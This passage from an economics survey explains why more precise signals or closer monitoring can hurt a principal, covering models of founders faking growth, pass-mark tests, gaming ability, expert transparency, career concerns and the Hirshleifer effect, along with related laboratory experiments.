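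Her payoff is therefore about zero at every belief below 0.5. It is also a convex function of her belief, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points. At p = 1 she has nothing left to learn, so her payoff equals the no-information value. Between p = 0.5 and p = 1, the no-information value follows a straight line that starts at zero, and her payoff can be neither above nor below this line.

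### Why slower decisions can help

Since the threshold depends on λ, an investor with very clear reports may gain from having fewer chances to stop. Suppose again that her initial belief is 0.6 and there is almost no noise. With two chances a year, she gets 0.16. With one chance every two and a half years (λ = 0.4), she is below the threshold and gets the full-information value, 0.4/0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 0.27. More frequent chances could not match this, since she would get only 0.2 even if they came almost continuously.

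Fewer chances to withdraw help because a bad founder then knows he will keep his funding for a good while even after the investor finds him out, so he has less reason to fake growth. Infrequent board meetings or a lack of buyers for her shares in effect commit the investor to patience. Ekmekci and colleagues point out that she may therefore not want to remove such obstacles.

The investor can also be too slow. At λ = 0.1 she learns the truth but waits ten years on average to use it, and her payoff is only 0.10. Delay helps her less if she is already very suspicious. At p = 0.9, her payoff is 0.40 with λ = 0.4 and 0.64 with λ = 2, because she is fairly sure she wants to leave and mainly needs the chance to do so.

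An investor with two chances a year wouldn't get the same benefit by promising to ignore four out of five of them, because once the reports had persuaded her that the company was bad, she would want to use the next chance. The founder would foresee this and keep inflating his results, so a delay helps only if she can't undo it.

### Patience and the ratchet effect

Patience solves the investor's problem if she alone is patient. Bad founders never copy perfectly, so each report contains some information, and her discount rate doesn't affect how intensively they copy. As r₂ goes to zero with r₁ fixed, she therefore loses almost nothing by waiting to learn the truth. Her cutoff rises to 1 and her payoff approaches the full-information value.

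If instead the founder becomes extremely patient and the investor does not, the founder cares far more about keeping the funding than about what he spends on inflation this month. His mimicking intensity approaches 1 at and below the cutoff, and the investor's payoff falls to the no-information value.

In the remaining case, the investor and the founder become patient at comparable rates, so r₂/r₁ approaches some positive number. The investor is then more willing to wait for information, and the founder is more willing to make sacrifices to hide it. The paper proves in its fourth theorem that the second effect outweighs the first. At p = 0.6, a very patient investor would get about 0.6 if the truth came out, since waiting for a chance to stop no longer reduces her payoff. She gets only about 0.2, the payoff from acting on her initial belief. A bad founder's payoff approaches u if the initial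 belief is below 0.5 and zero if it is above.

This result doesn't require the noise to disappear, but it is closely related to the previous theorem. Cutting both discount rates to a quarter has the same effect as keeping them fixed while doubling ψ and quadrupling λ, because the second case is the first with time measured in units four times as long. Greater patience therefore has the same effect as less noise and more frequent chances to stop, both of which push bad founders towards copying.

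Ekmekci and colleagues describe the outcome as an extreme form of the ratchet effect. The term comes from the study of planned economies, where a factory that beat its quota could expect a higher one the next year and so had reason to hold back. The planner would have learned more if he could have promised not to use what he learned. The start-up founder faces a similar problem because the investor can't promise not to use future reports against him, but he distorts his results upwards instead of downwards. A patient founder cares about all those future reports, so he will do almost anything to protect his reputation.

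The fourth theorem fits some relationships better than others. In the venture-capital version of the model, both discount rates include the arrival rate of the revealing event, so neither can fall below that rate, however patient the people are. Extreme patience in the model therefore requires a company whose quality would stay hidden almost for ever unless the reports revealed it, which is not true of a start-up about to launch its product.

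### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorems assume that the cost of copying, c, stays fixed as ψ rises. This makes sense if ψ rises because the noise falls. But ψ is μ/σ, so it also rises when μ, the gap in growth between good and bad companies, widens, and faking 50% growth probably costs more than faking 10%. If c rises with μ, the threshold r₁c/u rises too, and bad founders may give up copying. So the result is best read as a warning about removing noise. It doesn't show that investors should avoid measures on which good and bad companies differ widely.

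Another assumption is that the reported results matter to the investor only as information. She may gain more than she loses in information if bad companies respond to scrutiny by acquiring paying customers who stay, but she loses more than the model implies if they waste her money on promotions. Ekmekci and colleagues report in a footnote that their description of the equilibrium still holds if the founder's actions have some direct effect on the investor's payoff, but they don't include the analysis or extend the claim to the theorems about noise and patience. In the conclusion, they leave such direct effects for future work.

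The result depends heavily on the investor being able only to continue or stop. She can't vary the amount of funding with the results, tie the founder's pay to them, or fine him for inflating them. The threshold shows roughly how large a fine would have to be. In the example, an honest bad founder earns 2 a year while the funding lasts, and full copying costs him 1 of that. Exposure is worth 0.4 to him, so a fine would have to raise the expected cost of copying above 1.6, or 80% of his honest income, for very clear reports to reveal the truth. For a more patient founder, the figure would be closer to his whole income. Ekmekci and colleagues mention large fines, deadlines, grace periods and performance-based funding as possible remedies, but they don't solve for the best contract. Their result shows how badly an investor can do without such tools, and it shouldn't be applied unchanged to one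 who has them.

The hardest assumption to assess is that good companies do nothing. In practice, the founder of a good company who saw bad ones catching up might spend money to pull ahead, and if he could do this more cheaply than they could, the gap would open again. He might also inflate his own results just to avoid falling behind. The model can't show which would happen, or whether the investor would gain, because it gives the good founder no way to respond.

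## The same effect in one-off tests, and where it disappears

Good companies have no decision to make in the investor model, but in Si and Zhou's model every agent chooses how hard to try. The principal sets a single test and approves or rejects each agent on his score. Beyond a certain point, making the test more precise still harms her, though she always does better than with no test. The harm disappears when the agent's reward rises steadily with his reputation instead of depending on whether he is approved.

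### A test that anyone can work for

The agent's type θ is a number that only he knows. Effort e reduces his payoff by e/θ, so better types lose less from the same effort. Its only other effect is to raise his score. The principal sees only the score s = e + ε/ρ, where ε is noise and ρ is the score's precision. Approval is worth 1 to any agent and v(θ) to the principal, which is negative for bad types and positive for good ones. Rejection is worth zero to both.

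Si and Zhou assume a pessimistic prior: v(θ) is zero or less on average, so without a test the decision-maker would reject everyone. Precision does harm under the weaker condition that v(θ)/θ is negative on average. If that condition fails, the decision-maker approves everyone and nobody makes an effort.

In the main example, types are spread evenly between 5 and 15, and the principal's payoff from approving type θ is v(θ) = θ − 11. Types above 11 are good, and they make up 40% of applicants. The average type is 10, so approving everyone would lose the principal an average of 1 per applicant.

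She approves anyone who scores above a pass mark. Extra effort is worth most to an agent close to that mark, because it is most likely to change whether he passes. If he would end up far below it, he may as well do nothing. Each agent therefore either stays idle and hopes for a lucky score, or does enough to clear the mark by some margin. Since effort is easier for better types, only agents above a cutoff type θ̂ make an effort.

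There is always an equilibrium in which nobody tries and the principal rejects everyone. Once precision is high enough, there is also a semi-separating equilibrium, in which all the good types and the better bad types (those between θ̂ and 11) try. Other equilibria can exist at a given noise level, but Si and Zhou prove that only these two remain as the noise vanishes. Their results about precision concern the semi-separating equilibrium, which is better for both sides when precision is high.

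### What a more precise test changes

A rise in ρ affects the principal in three ways:

- Idle bad types pass less often by luck, which helps her.
- Agents who try pass more reliably. This helps her when they are good and hurts her when they are bad.
- More bad types find it worthwhile to try, which hurts her.

The table gives equilibrium solutions for the example, to indicate roughly how large the effects are. It uses exponential noise, with density ½e^(−|ε|), one of the two kinds in Si and Zhou's illustrations. With this noise, if an agent of type θ tries, it passes with probability 1 − 1/(ρθ).

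| Precision ρ | Lowest type that tries | Idle agent's chance of passing | Average good type's chance of passing | Share of bad types that try | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 11.0 | 10% | 76% | under 1% | 0.43 |
| 0.39 | 9.8 | 8% | 80% | 20% | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 8.8 | 4% | 84% | 36% | 0.43 |
| 0.7 | 8.1 | 1% | 89% | 48% | 0.35 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 0.2% | 92% | 52% | 0.30 |
| No noise (limit) | 7.8 | 0% | 100% | 54% | 0.28 |

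The semi-separating equilibrium first appears at about ρ = 0.32. Her payoff peaks near ρ = 0.39 and then falls all the way to the limit.

Between ρ = 0.39 and ρ = 1, her gain from approving good types rises from 0.65 to 0.74, and her loss from idle agents who pass by luck falls from 0.13 to almost nothing. Together these changes raise her payoff by about 0.22. But her loss from bad types who make an effort and pass rises from 0.06 to 0.44, which lowers her payoff by 0.38.

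They start trying because a more precise test makes effort more dependable and passing by luck less likely. An agent of type 8, whom she would give up 3 to avoid, is an example. At ρ = 0.39, the pass mark is about 4.8. His best effort would reduce his payoff by 0.74 and give him a 68% chance of passing, so he would lose on average. If he stays idle, he still has an 8% chance of passing. At ρ = 1, the pass mark is about 5.5 and his best effort reduces his payoff by 0.86, but he passes 87.5% of the time and comes out slightly ahead, while idling gets him almost nothing.

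### Why the harm wins when precision is high

Si and Zhou prove that this pattern is general in their model. The principal's payoff rises with precision just after the semi-separating equilibrium appears and falls once precision is high enough.

At the start, the bad types who are drawn into trying are only just below 11, so she loses almost nothing by approving them. By ρ = 1 the newcomers are near 7.85, and she loses more than 3 on each one she approves. An agent who switches from idleness to effort also goes from almost no chance of passing to a very good one. The idle agents hardly ever pass, so she has no comparable gain left to make from them.

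All these effects shrink as the noise vanishes, so the proof compares how fast they shrink. The benefit from fewer lucky passes becomes negligible next to the damage from new bad types who try. The greater reliability for those already trying also stops being an important benefit. Bad types find effort harder and leave themselves a thinner margin above the pass mark, so when precision is already high, removing a little more noise lowers their risk of failing at least as much as it lowers the risk for good types.

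Si and Zhou attribute the loss at high precision to bad types who start making an effort. That is right with exponential noise. With normal noise, their formulas imply that when very little noise is left, almost every type that will ever try is already trying, and the last small losses come mainly from bad types failing less often than before. She still ends up far below full information because of the number of bad types who have taken up effort.

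### How much she gets without noise

The limit can be worked out by hand. The principal must be indifferent between approving and rejecting applicants who only just reach the pass mark, since otherwise she would move the mark. So the average value of these applicants must be zero.

Who are these borderline applicants? An agent who tries keeps adding effort until one more unit raises his chance of passing by exactly its cost, 1/θ. That rise in his chance equals the density of his score at the pass mark. Type θ therefore turns up at the mark with a weight of 1/θ, and low types are overrepresented there because of their thin margins. Idle agents almost never get that far when the noise is small. If x is the lowest type that tries, the condition is

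∫ from x to 15 of (θ − 11)/θ dθ = (15 − x) − 11 ln(15/x) = 0,

which gives x ≈ 7.78. Everyone above 7.78 makes an effort of 7.78 and passes, and everyone below stays idle and fails. The lowest type that tries spends the whole value of approval on getting it.

The principal's payoff is then

(1/10) ∫ from 7.78 to 15 of (θ − 11) dθ = (4² − 3.22²)/20 ≈ 0.28.

If she could see types directly, she would approve only those above 11 and get 4²/20 = 0.80. A test with no noise therefore gives her about a third of that. If the borderline applicants had been as good as the average agent who tries, the cutoff would have fallen to 7 and she would have got nothing.

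She would do better with a higher pass mark, but she can't credibly promise to enforce it. Once the applicants have put in their effort, it would be a mistake to reject those who are good on average. Si and Zhou show that precision no longer does harm if she can commit to a high enough mark beforehand.

Mistakes that persist when the noise is tiny are familiar in games like this one. In *Noise-proof equilibria in two-action signaling games*, Carlsson and Dasgupta (1997) studied games where the receiver has two possible actions, focusing on equilibria that survive when slight noise is added to what she sees. They proved that, under standard conditions, in every such equilibrium she sometimes chooses an action she would have rejected with full information.

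### Which agents become easier to tell apart

Si and Zhou use Lehmann's accuracy order to compare one good type with one bad type at a time. Greater precision makes it easier to tell a good type from a bad type who still stays idle, but harder to tell a good type from a bad type who tries.

In the example, agents of types 6 and 8 both stay idle at ρ = 0.39 and pass 8% of the time, while type 13 passes 80% of the time. At ρ = 1, type 6 almost never passes, but type 8 passes 87.5% of the time and type 13 passes 92%. The gap between types 8 and 13 shrinks from 73 percentage points to 5, so she loses the ability to spot moderately bad agents such as type 8.

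As precision rises, she rejects fewer good types, but once precision is high, further increases lead her to approve more bad ones. About 71% of the agents she approves are good at ρ = 0.39, but only 57% are at ρ = 1. An institution that tracked only the good applicants it wrongly rejected would consider the more precise test a success.

### Why agents gain, and how a disadvantage can reverse

Applicants do better on average under the more precise test. In the example, the approval rate rises from 45% at ρ = 0.39 to 65% at ρ = 1. The average cost of effort also rises, from 0.30 to 0.46, but the extra approvals outweigh the increase, and the average payoff net of effort cost goes from 0.15 to 0.19. The lowest types lose because they no longer get approved by luck. Si and Zhou prove that once precision is high, raising it further increases the approval rate and, under a mild condition on the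 tails of the noise, the average payoff.

A principal may therefore prefer applicants from a group with noisier scores, even if she approves a smaller share of them. Suppose two groups have the same distribution of types, but group B takes the test in a second language, so ρ is 0.5 for group B and 1 for group A. She approves 65% of group A and 53% of group B, but an applicant from group B is worth 0.43 to her on average, compared with 0.30 for one from group A. If she had one interview to offer and had to choose a group before seeing any scores, she would pick group B, because fewer of its bad types would be working to pass.

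Si and Zhou call this a reversal of discrimination and offer it as a reason why an institution might steer recruitment towards a group that it later approves less often. They add that a gap at one stage doesn't establish discrimination over the whole process. The reversal depends on both measures being more precise than is good for the principal. If group B's scores were so noisy that she learned very little from them, she would prefer group A at both stages.

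### A reward without a pass mark

Precision encourages effort in many settings, but that alone doesn't cause harm. Si and Zhou show this with a second model in which nobody passes or fails. Types are normally distributed with mean μ and variance ω², and the noise in the score is normally distributed with variance 1/ρ². The agent's reward is his reputation, which is the market's best estimate of his type after seeing the score. His natural level of effort is θ, and choosing effort e reduces his payoff by ½(e − θ)².

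In the only equilibrium in which effort and reputation are linear, each extra point of score raises the agent's reputation by

k = ω²/(ω² + 1/ρ²).

The benefit of effort is the same for everyone and at every score, so every type adds the same amount, k, to his natural level. The market knows k and subtracts it. The gaps between types don't change, and the noise around them is smaller.

With ω² = 1, an increase in ρ from 1 to 3 raises k from 0.5 to 0.9, so everyone inflates his score by almost twice as much. The market nevertheless learns more. The variance of its estimates across agents is

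ω⁴/(ω² + 1/ρ²),

which also rises from 0.5 to 0.9. (If it learned nothing, it would give everyone the same estimate and this variance would be zero.) More widely spread estimates are useful to any principal whose payoff is a convex function of them, as it is when she can act on good news and ignore bad news. She always gains from precision in this model. The agents lose instead, since on average reputation always comes to μ and each of them spends ½k² on inflation that fools nobody.

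### What the harm requires

The two models differ in how agents respond. In the reputation model, everyone manipulates slightly more, which economists call a change on the intensive margin. Under a pass mark, some agents go from not manipulating at all to manipulating a great deal, a change on the extensive margin. Their scores then resemble those of agents they were once easy to tell apart from. Si and Zhou conclude that this switching causes the harm.

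The effect doesn't depend on the linear cost of effort. In a simulation of the example with normal noise and a cost of e²/(2θ), the marginal cost of effort starts near zero, so even low types do a little. Agents still jump between low and high effort when precision is high, and the principal's payoff still rises and then falls as precision increases.

They also simulate a version in which an agent can only try or not try, at a cost of 8/θ. As the noise vanishes, every type above 8 tries, and the principal gets (4² − 3²)/20 = 0.35. If trying cost 12/θ instead, no type below 12 would ever find it worthwhile, so the agents drawn in by greater precision would all be good and the principal would have no reason to fear them. The danger of greater precision therefore depends on which types are on the verge of trying. It is smaller for a professional exam that only competent candidates find worth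 preparing for than for one that a determined weak candidate can cram for.

The switching condition is less firmly established than the harm itself. One model with neither switching nor harm shows that switching can matter, but not that harm always requires it. The investor model is a counterexample, because harm occurs there even though the founder can copy a good company to any degree and changes that degree gradually. In both harmful cases, the principal makes a yes-or-no decision, and an agent's incentive to inflate the measure is greatest near the principal's cutoff. Si and Zhou conjecture that rewards with more than two steps would generally cause trouble too.

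### Competition for a fixed number of places

The effect can disappear when agents compete for a yes-or-no decision. Suppose two agents apply for one post and the principal has to fill it. Better types try harder, so she wants the higher scorer both before and after she sees the results. She is never tempted to be lenient, because there is no pass mark to lower.

No fixed amount of effort guarantees the post either. If a type 8 works as hard as a type 9 would, he still loses to most of the types above 9. As the noise vanishes, the contest turns into an all-pay auction, in which everyone pays his bid and the highest bidder wins. In the example, type θ exerts effort (θ² − 25)/20, which is 0 for type 5, 3.75 for type 10 and 10 for type 15. Effort rises smoothly with quality, so the better candidate always wins. The average quality of the better of two candidates is 11.67, so the principal's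 payoff is 0.67, the most she can get if she has to appoint one of them.

Competition protects her from faked quality, but she still has to appoint one of the two candidates, and 36% of the time both are bad. Si and Zhou prove the result only for the limit with two agents and one post. For a large pool and a fixed quota, they say only that the same protection may apply. Many real quotas are also flexible, and a university that can admit a few extra students when the scores look good is partly using a pass mark.

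### What happens in the laboratory

Economists had tested how noise affects this kind of behavior before Si and Zhou wrote. The most detailed results come from *Signaling in Deterministic and Stochastic Settings* (Jeitschko and Normann, 2011), which reports an experiment with 160 people at the University of Bonn. In each of 40 rounds, a "worker" chose an effort level between 25 and 65, and a "manager" saw the result and decided whether to hire. Effort was a number with a cost attached, and no one did real work.

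Natural effort was 50 for high-type workers and 40 for low types. A worker earned 100 points, minus half the squared difference between his actual and natural effort, plus another 100 if the manager hired him. Managers earned 100 for hiring a high type or turning down a low type, and nothing otherwise. Players met a new partner each round and swapped roles every five rounds. Managers saw effort exactly in half the sessions, and with normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5 in the other half. The chance that a worker was a high type was either one third or two thirds.

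When two thirds of workers are high types, the theory predicts that noise helps the managers. Without noise, everyone chooses an effort of 50, and managers hire everyone because each worker is probably a high type. High types then have no reason to do more, and low types gain by copying them. With noise, a worker could fall short by bad luck, so high types raise their effort to 54 while low types stop at 48, which makes the scores somewhat informative.

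The share of correct decisions is calculated from the hiring rates that Jeitschko and Normann report, weighted by the probability of each type. The observed figures cover the last 20 rounds, after players had had time to learn.

| Chance of a high type | Predicted, no noise | Predicted, noise | Observed, no noise | Observed, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 100% | 90% | 72% | 69% |
| Two thirds | 67% | 76% | 75% | 70% |

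With two thirds high types, noise was predicted to raise the share of correct decisions by nine percentage points, but the share fell by five. The main reason is that low types copied high types less than predicted. Without noise, only about half of the low types chose exactly 50, and managers hired 47% of low types instead of all of them. The fall could also be due to chance, because each condition had only four independent groups of players, and pairwise comparisons of hiring rates with and without noise found no significant differences.

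The players did respond to noise in some of the ways the theory predicts. When two thirds of the workers were high types, the gap in effort between the types was 5.8 with noise and 4.0 without, against predictions of 6 and 0. Low types chose an effort strictly between 40 and 50 in 39% of cases with noise and under 6% without. That makes sense, since an effort of 45 reveals a low type if the manager sees it exactly, but with noise she may mistake it for a high type's effort. The players also had little reason to work out the equilibrium. Given how managers behaved, no type of worker lost more than 5.6% of his expected payoff by choosing the average effort instead of the best one.

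In *Noisy signaling*, De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) varied the amount of noise in a game closer to Si and Zhou's, because effort is pure waste for both types. High types who want to stand out put in more effort as noise increased, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that when the odds are against a high type, no equilibrium separates the types at low noise. According to the 2009 working paper version, such an equilibrium reappears at intermediate and high noise.

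Si and Zhou's analysis suggests why. If only high types made an effort, a principal with an almost noiseless test would approve anyone whose score was visibly above zero. High types would then do just enough to be approved, and low types would find it worthwhile to do the same. In the laboratory, though, players separated at low noise anyway, and moved towards all behaving alike as noise increased. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof explain this lasting departure from equilibrium with a simple model in which players learn from experience and imitate others.

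Precise signals therefore worked better than equilibrium theory predicts at low noise in this game, and without noise in Jeitschko and Normann's game when two thirds of workers were high types. When only one third were high types, precise signals did much worse than predicted, and managers who saw effort exactly decided correctly 72% of the time instead of the predicted 100%. Low types then chose an average effort of 44 instead of the predicted 40, and high types chose 52 instead of 54, which made them harder to tell apart. So the experiments don't show that people generally mimic less than the theory predicts. The players were also new to the game and had little at stake, whereas job applicants and exam candidates have more to gain and can pay for coaching.

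Neither experiment tests Si and Zhou's main result directly. In Jeitschko and Normann's design, noise was supposed to help by getting high types to do more, whereas in Si and Zhou's model it helps by getting bad types to give up. Both experiments also used two types, while the harm in Si and Zhou's model grows as precision draws in worse and worse types from a continuous range. A direct test would need several types, odds that favor rejection, at least three levels of precision, and a measure of the principals' earnings at each level.

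A later experiment found that a blunter measure increased cooperation. In *Less sensitive reputation spurs cooperation*, Greiff and Paetzel (2016) had people play a repeated public good game with changing partners under noisy reputation systems. People contributed more to the common pot when reputations were less sensitive. This benefit differs from better learning, because contributions could rise without an observer getting any better at telling generous people from selfish ones.

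## Other reasons why closer monitoring can backfire

Closer monitoring can weaken cooperation, as in Greiff and Paetzel's experiment, but it can also do harm in several other ways, most of which don't involve faked quality. An expert may play safe because his employer is watching, a worker may lose his reason to try hard, and accurate news may arrive before anyone can insure against it. The mechanism closest to the investor model and the one-off test does involve faking, but it depends on some agents being better at faking than others.

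### When some agents are better at gaming than others

Two pupils who understand mathematics equally well can get different marks because one had a tutor who knew the exam. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study agents who differ in both their natural action, what they would do if nobody were judging them, and their gaming ability, which determines how easily they can go beyond it. The principal wants to know the natural action, which here stands for quality, but a high reading could come from a good agent or a skilled gamer. They show that when agents have more to gain from a high reading, or can manipulate it more easily, it reveals more about gaming ability and less about quality.

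Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, use a linear version that shows how this happens. Write η for an agent's quality and γ for his gaming ability. For each point on the measure, the principal raises his reward, such as a loan or a scholarship, by β. Adding b points costs him b²/(2mγ), so the last point costs b/(mγ). He adds points until that cost equals β, which means that b = mβγ. The principal therefore sees

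x = η + mβγ.

The number m is the same for everyone. It is higher when the stakes are higher or the measure is easier to manipulate.

If quality and gaming ability are unrelated, the share of the variance of x that comes from quality is

Var(η) / [Var(η) + m²β²Var(γ)].

With m and both variances equal to 1, this share of the variance is 1/(1 + β²), and the rest comes from gaming ability. The share is 100% when β = 0, 80% when β = 0.5, 50% when β = 1 and 20% when β = 2. The measure is perfectly accurate when nobody acts on it and becomes less accurate as the principal relies on it more.

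All of this loss comes from differences in gaming ability, γ. If γ were the same for every agent, they would all add the same number of points, and the principal could subtract them. This is why inflation did no harm in Si and Zhou's model of reputation without a pass mark. Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) extends the analysis to a principal who judges agents on several features, and differences in agents' ability to distort those features again make her estimate of quality less accurate.

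Gaming ability and quality may also be correlated. Frankel and Kartik expect a positive correlation in school tests, because richer families can pay for both good schooling and test preparation. They think a negative correlation is plausible for online sellers, since those who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. At β = 1, x explains 50% of the variation in quality if gaming ability and quality are uncorrelated, 75% if their correlation is 0.5, and 25% if it is −0.5.

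The principal's choice of β depends in turn on how informative x is. Suppose she first studies data from agents who have no reason to game x. One point of x corresponds to one point of quality, so she sets β = 1. The agents then start gaming x, and in the new data a point of x corresponds to only half a point of quality. If she lowers β to 0.5, gaming falls and a point of x corresponds to 0.8 points of quality. If she keeps adjusting, β settles at an equilibrium of about 0.68, where her rule fits the data it produces. She would do better if she could commit to a lower β.

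### Why more observers can mean less information

Frankel and Kartik point out in the 2019 paper that showing agents' actions to additional observers can leave the existing ones less well informed. Suppose only a lender uses a credit score, with m = 1, and in equilibrium the score explains 68% of the variation in borrowers' quality. Then an insurer that wants to know the same thing about borrowers, and matters just as much to them, begins to reward the same score. Each point now earns two rewards, which has the same effect as doubling m. Both firms' β settles at 0.5, and the score explains only 50% of the variation.

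The insurer gains, since it knew nothing before. The lender knows less than before, even though it uses the same score for the same purpose. The damage is limited because the lender also trusts the score less, so the total reward for an extra point rises by about half instead of doubling. A lender that sells access to its scores will take its own loss into account, but the insurer has no reason to consider how its use of the score affects the lender.

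### Whether less noise also does harm in this model

The examples so far show the harm from higher stakes. The linear model has no random noise, so they can't show whether removing noise does harm too. We can add some to x and let the principal adjust β as before. The table gives the share of the variation in quality that she can explain in equilibrium, again with m and the variances of quality and gaming ability equal to 1. When gaming ability has a correlation of −0.9 with quality, bad agents inflate more than good ones, which narrows the gap between them. The last column shows the average share of the gap that this extra inflation closes.

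| Variance of the noise | Share explained, no correlation | Share explained, correlation −0.9 | Share of the gap closed, correlation −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 21% | 26% |
| 1 | 45% | 26% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 28% | 53% |
| 0 | 68% | 16% | 83% |

Without a correlation, less noise always helps. The principal relies more on a cleaner score, so agents inflate it more, but this offsets only part of the gain. In this case β equals the share of the variation that the score explains, so she raises β only if the score has become more informative.

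When the best gamers are mostly bad agents, removing the last of the noise does a lot of harm. A more trusted score gives these agents the strongest incentive to inflate it, and they nearly catch up with the good agents. The investor model is an extreme case of this, because only the founders of bad companies can inflate their results. But the correlation between gaming ability and quality here is −0.9, which is very strong. At −0.5, with the same stakes, reducing noise helps all the way down to zero. So differences in gaming ability make higher stakes harmful in many cases, but make precision harmful only in special ones.

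Making a metric harder to game can also backfire. Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, show that a partial improvement can increase gaming when the metric determines wages, credit terms or other prices and most of its variation already comes from gaming. The market relies more on the cleaner metric, which encourages gaming more than the improvement discourages it. If the metric is instead used to rank people for a fixed number of places, Gans and Kominers find that the improvement always reduces average gaming. Si and Zhou's contest for a single post was also safer than a pass mark, though for a different reason.

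### When an expert hides his opinion

A principal who hires an expert can judge the expert by his decisions or by their results. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, shows that seeing the results helps the principal, but seeing the decisions as well can hurt her.

His numerical example can be retold with a fund manager who has to buy one of two assets, A or B. Only one will pay off, and each is equally likely to do so. Half of all managers are good, but no manager knows whether he is. A good manager always recognizes when A is the winner, but when B is the winner, his hunch is right only half the time. A bad manager's hunch is right half the time whichever asset wins. Managers care only about how likely investors think they are to be good.

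Suppose investors see whether the purchase paid off but not which asset the manager bought. If he follows his hunch, they raise the probability that he is good from 50% to 60% after a success and lower it to 33% after a failure. (Prat gives 40% after a failure, but Bayes' rule gives one third. The difference doesn't affect the argument.) He wants to succeed, so he follows his hunch, and the purchase pays off 62.5% of the time.

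Now suppose investors also see which asset he bought, and expect him to follow his hunch. If he buys A, they think he is good with probability 67% when A wins and 50% when B wins. If he buys B, they think he is good with probability 0% when A wins, because a good manager would never have missed it, and 50% when B wins. Buying A is at least as good for his reputation whichever asset wins, so he buys it even when his hunch favors B, and following the hunch is not an equilibrium. Every manager buys the same asset, it pays off only half the time, and investors learn nothing about who is good.

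The investors get worse decisions now and can't choose a better manager for next time. Prat calls these losses of discipline and sorting. Both happen because the manager ignores what he knows. The two assets cost him the same to buy.

Monitoring does harm here only if one opinion is much better evidence of ability than the other. If good managers recognized B as the winner at least 75% of the time, buying B would no longer look so bad, and managers would follow their hunches even with investors watching. Seeing the purchases would then help investors judge the managers. Prat finds a conflict between what investors want before and after the decision. Once a manager has acted on his hunch, investors always gain from finding out what he bought, and they gain most when one choice is much better evidence of ability than the other. In those same cases, they would have done better to promise in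 advance not to look.

Prat concludes that a principal should be more willing to reveal an expert's decisions when she can also observe their consequences, and that she shouldn't reveal them before the consequences are known. An expert who goes against his own information is more likely to fail, but that risk deters him only if the principal will find out. Prat notes that more than 30 countries with open-government codes allowed some secrecy while officials were still deciding. In Sweden, citizens had no right to information about a public decision until the government carried it out.

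These rules fit the theory but have other explanations, such as preventing leaks during negotiations. Prat also cites a 1992 study by Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny in which American pension funds did worse than mutual funds. He would predict this result because pension sponsors talk to their managers about strategy, while mutual fund investors mostly look at returns. But the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

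Prat's argument also depends on the principal being unable to work out the decision from the result. *Motivating Careerists* (Liu, 2026) considers political reforms, where this condition often fails because everyone can see whether an official launched a reform. The official must then put effort into carrying it out. If his superior sees the outcome but not the effort, she takes success as a sign that he shares her goals, so she keeps him after a success and replaces him after a failure. This gives him a strong reason to make the reform work. If she also sees his effort, she may be convinced that he shares her goals and want to keep him even when the reform fails. Liu finds that hiding the outcome is always worst for the superior, but that showing her either the outcome alone or both the outcome and the effort can be best.

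### When better information weakens effort

Monitoring is often also meant to make people work. Holmström proved in 1979 that extra information about the agent never hurts a principal who can write a contract that ties pay to everything she observes. His later work on career concerns deals with agents who have no such contract and work hard because good results will persuade employers that they are talented.

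In the standard version of this model, output is the sum of talent, effort and normally distributed noise, and the agent knows no more about his talent than employers do. One more unit of output raises the employers' estimate of his talent by

Var(talent) / [Var(talent) + Var(noise)].

This fraction is his incentive to work. If the variance of talent is 1, reducing the variance of the noise from 3 to 1 doubles the incentive from 0.25 to 0.5, so a more precise measure of output increases effort here. But if employers already know a lot about him, so that the variance of talent is only one third, the incentive falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Holmström argued that someone whose ability is already well known has little reason to work hard to prove it.

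New information that effort doesn't influence can also make people work less. Suppose that employers see a worker's output, with noise of variance 1, and then also see the result of an equally noisy aptitude test. They now give his output a weight of one third instead of one half, so he works less. They also judge his talent more accurately, because they can explain two thirds of the variation in talent instead of one half.

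Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) gave examples in which even a more precise measure of output itself reduces effort. An invented case shows one way this can happen. Half of all researchers are talented and produce a brilliant result half the time, while the rest never do. When a project doesn't turn out brilliantly, hard work can make it a modest success instead of a failure, and is equally likely to do so for both types.

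If employers can tell brilliant results from modest ones, they put the chance that a researcher is talented at 33% after either a modest success or a failure, so he has no reason to work hard. If they see only whether the project succeeded, they can't tell a modest success from a brilliant one, and a modest success improves his reputation. Suppose that hard work rescues half of the projects that aren't brilliant. Employers then put the chance that he is talented at 60% after a success and 33% after a failure. The coarser measure makes him work hard, but employers learn less about his talent from it.

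A more precise measure increases effort when effort and talent raise the same number, as in the standard model. It can reduce effort when it separates the results of talent from those of hard work. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole also found general conditions under which an additional signal increases effort. Prat reviews this literature in the 2002 version of his paper and adds a result by Crémer about principals who can renegotiate contracts. A principal who can easily find out why performance was poor will be tempted to excuse it, which makes her threat to punish it less credible. Prat notes that in all of these cases discipline gets worse but talent becomes easier to identify.

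Closer monitoring can also work as intended. Paravisini and Schoar (2012), in *The Information and Agency Effects of Scores*, report a randomized trial at a bank that lent mainly to small businesses. The bank's credit committees put more effort into difficult applications, and got more done, when they had a computer-generated credit score for the applicant. Output also rose when committees had no score but expected one to become available later. They had learned nothing new about the applicant, so the prospect of a later check seems to have been enough to raise output. The trial measured the committees' work, and doesn't show what would happen if borrowers learned to inflate their scores.

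### When accurate information comes too early

In 1971, the American economist Jack Hirshleifer described how disclosure can do harm even without manipulation or a change in effort. Suppose a flood will destroy one of 100 houses, each worth $100,000, and nobody knows which. The owners can insure each other for $1,000 apiece. If a perfect forecast reveals which house will be destroyed before they do so, the other 99 owners have no reason to join, and the unlucky owner bears the whole loss. Before the forecast is announced, every owner who dislikes risk would prefer that it not be. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect.

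The same forecast would do no harm if it came after the owners had signed their insurance contracts, and it could be useful if the owner had time to protect the house. Information does harm when it arrives before people can share a risk and they can't use it to reduce that risk.

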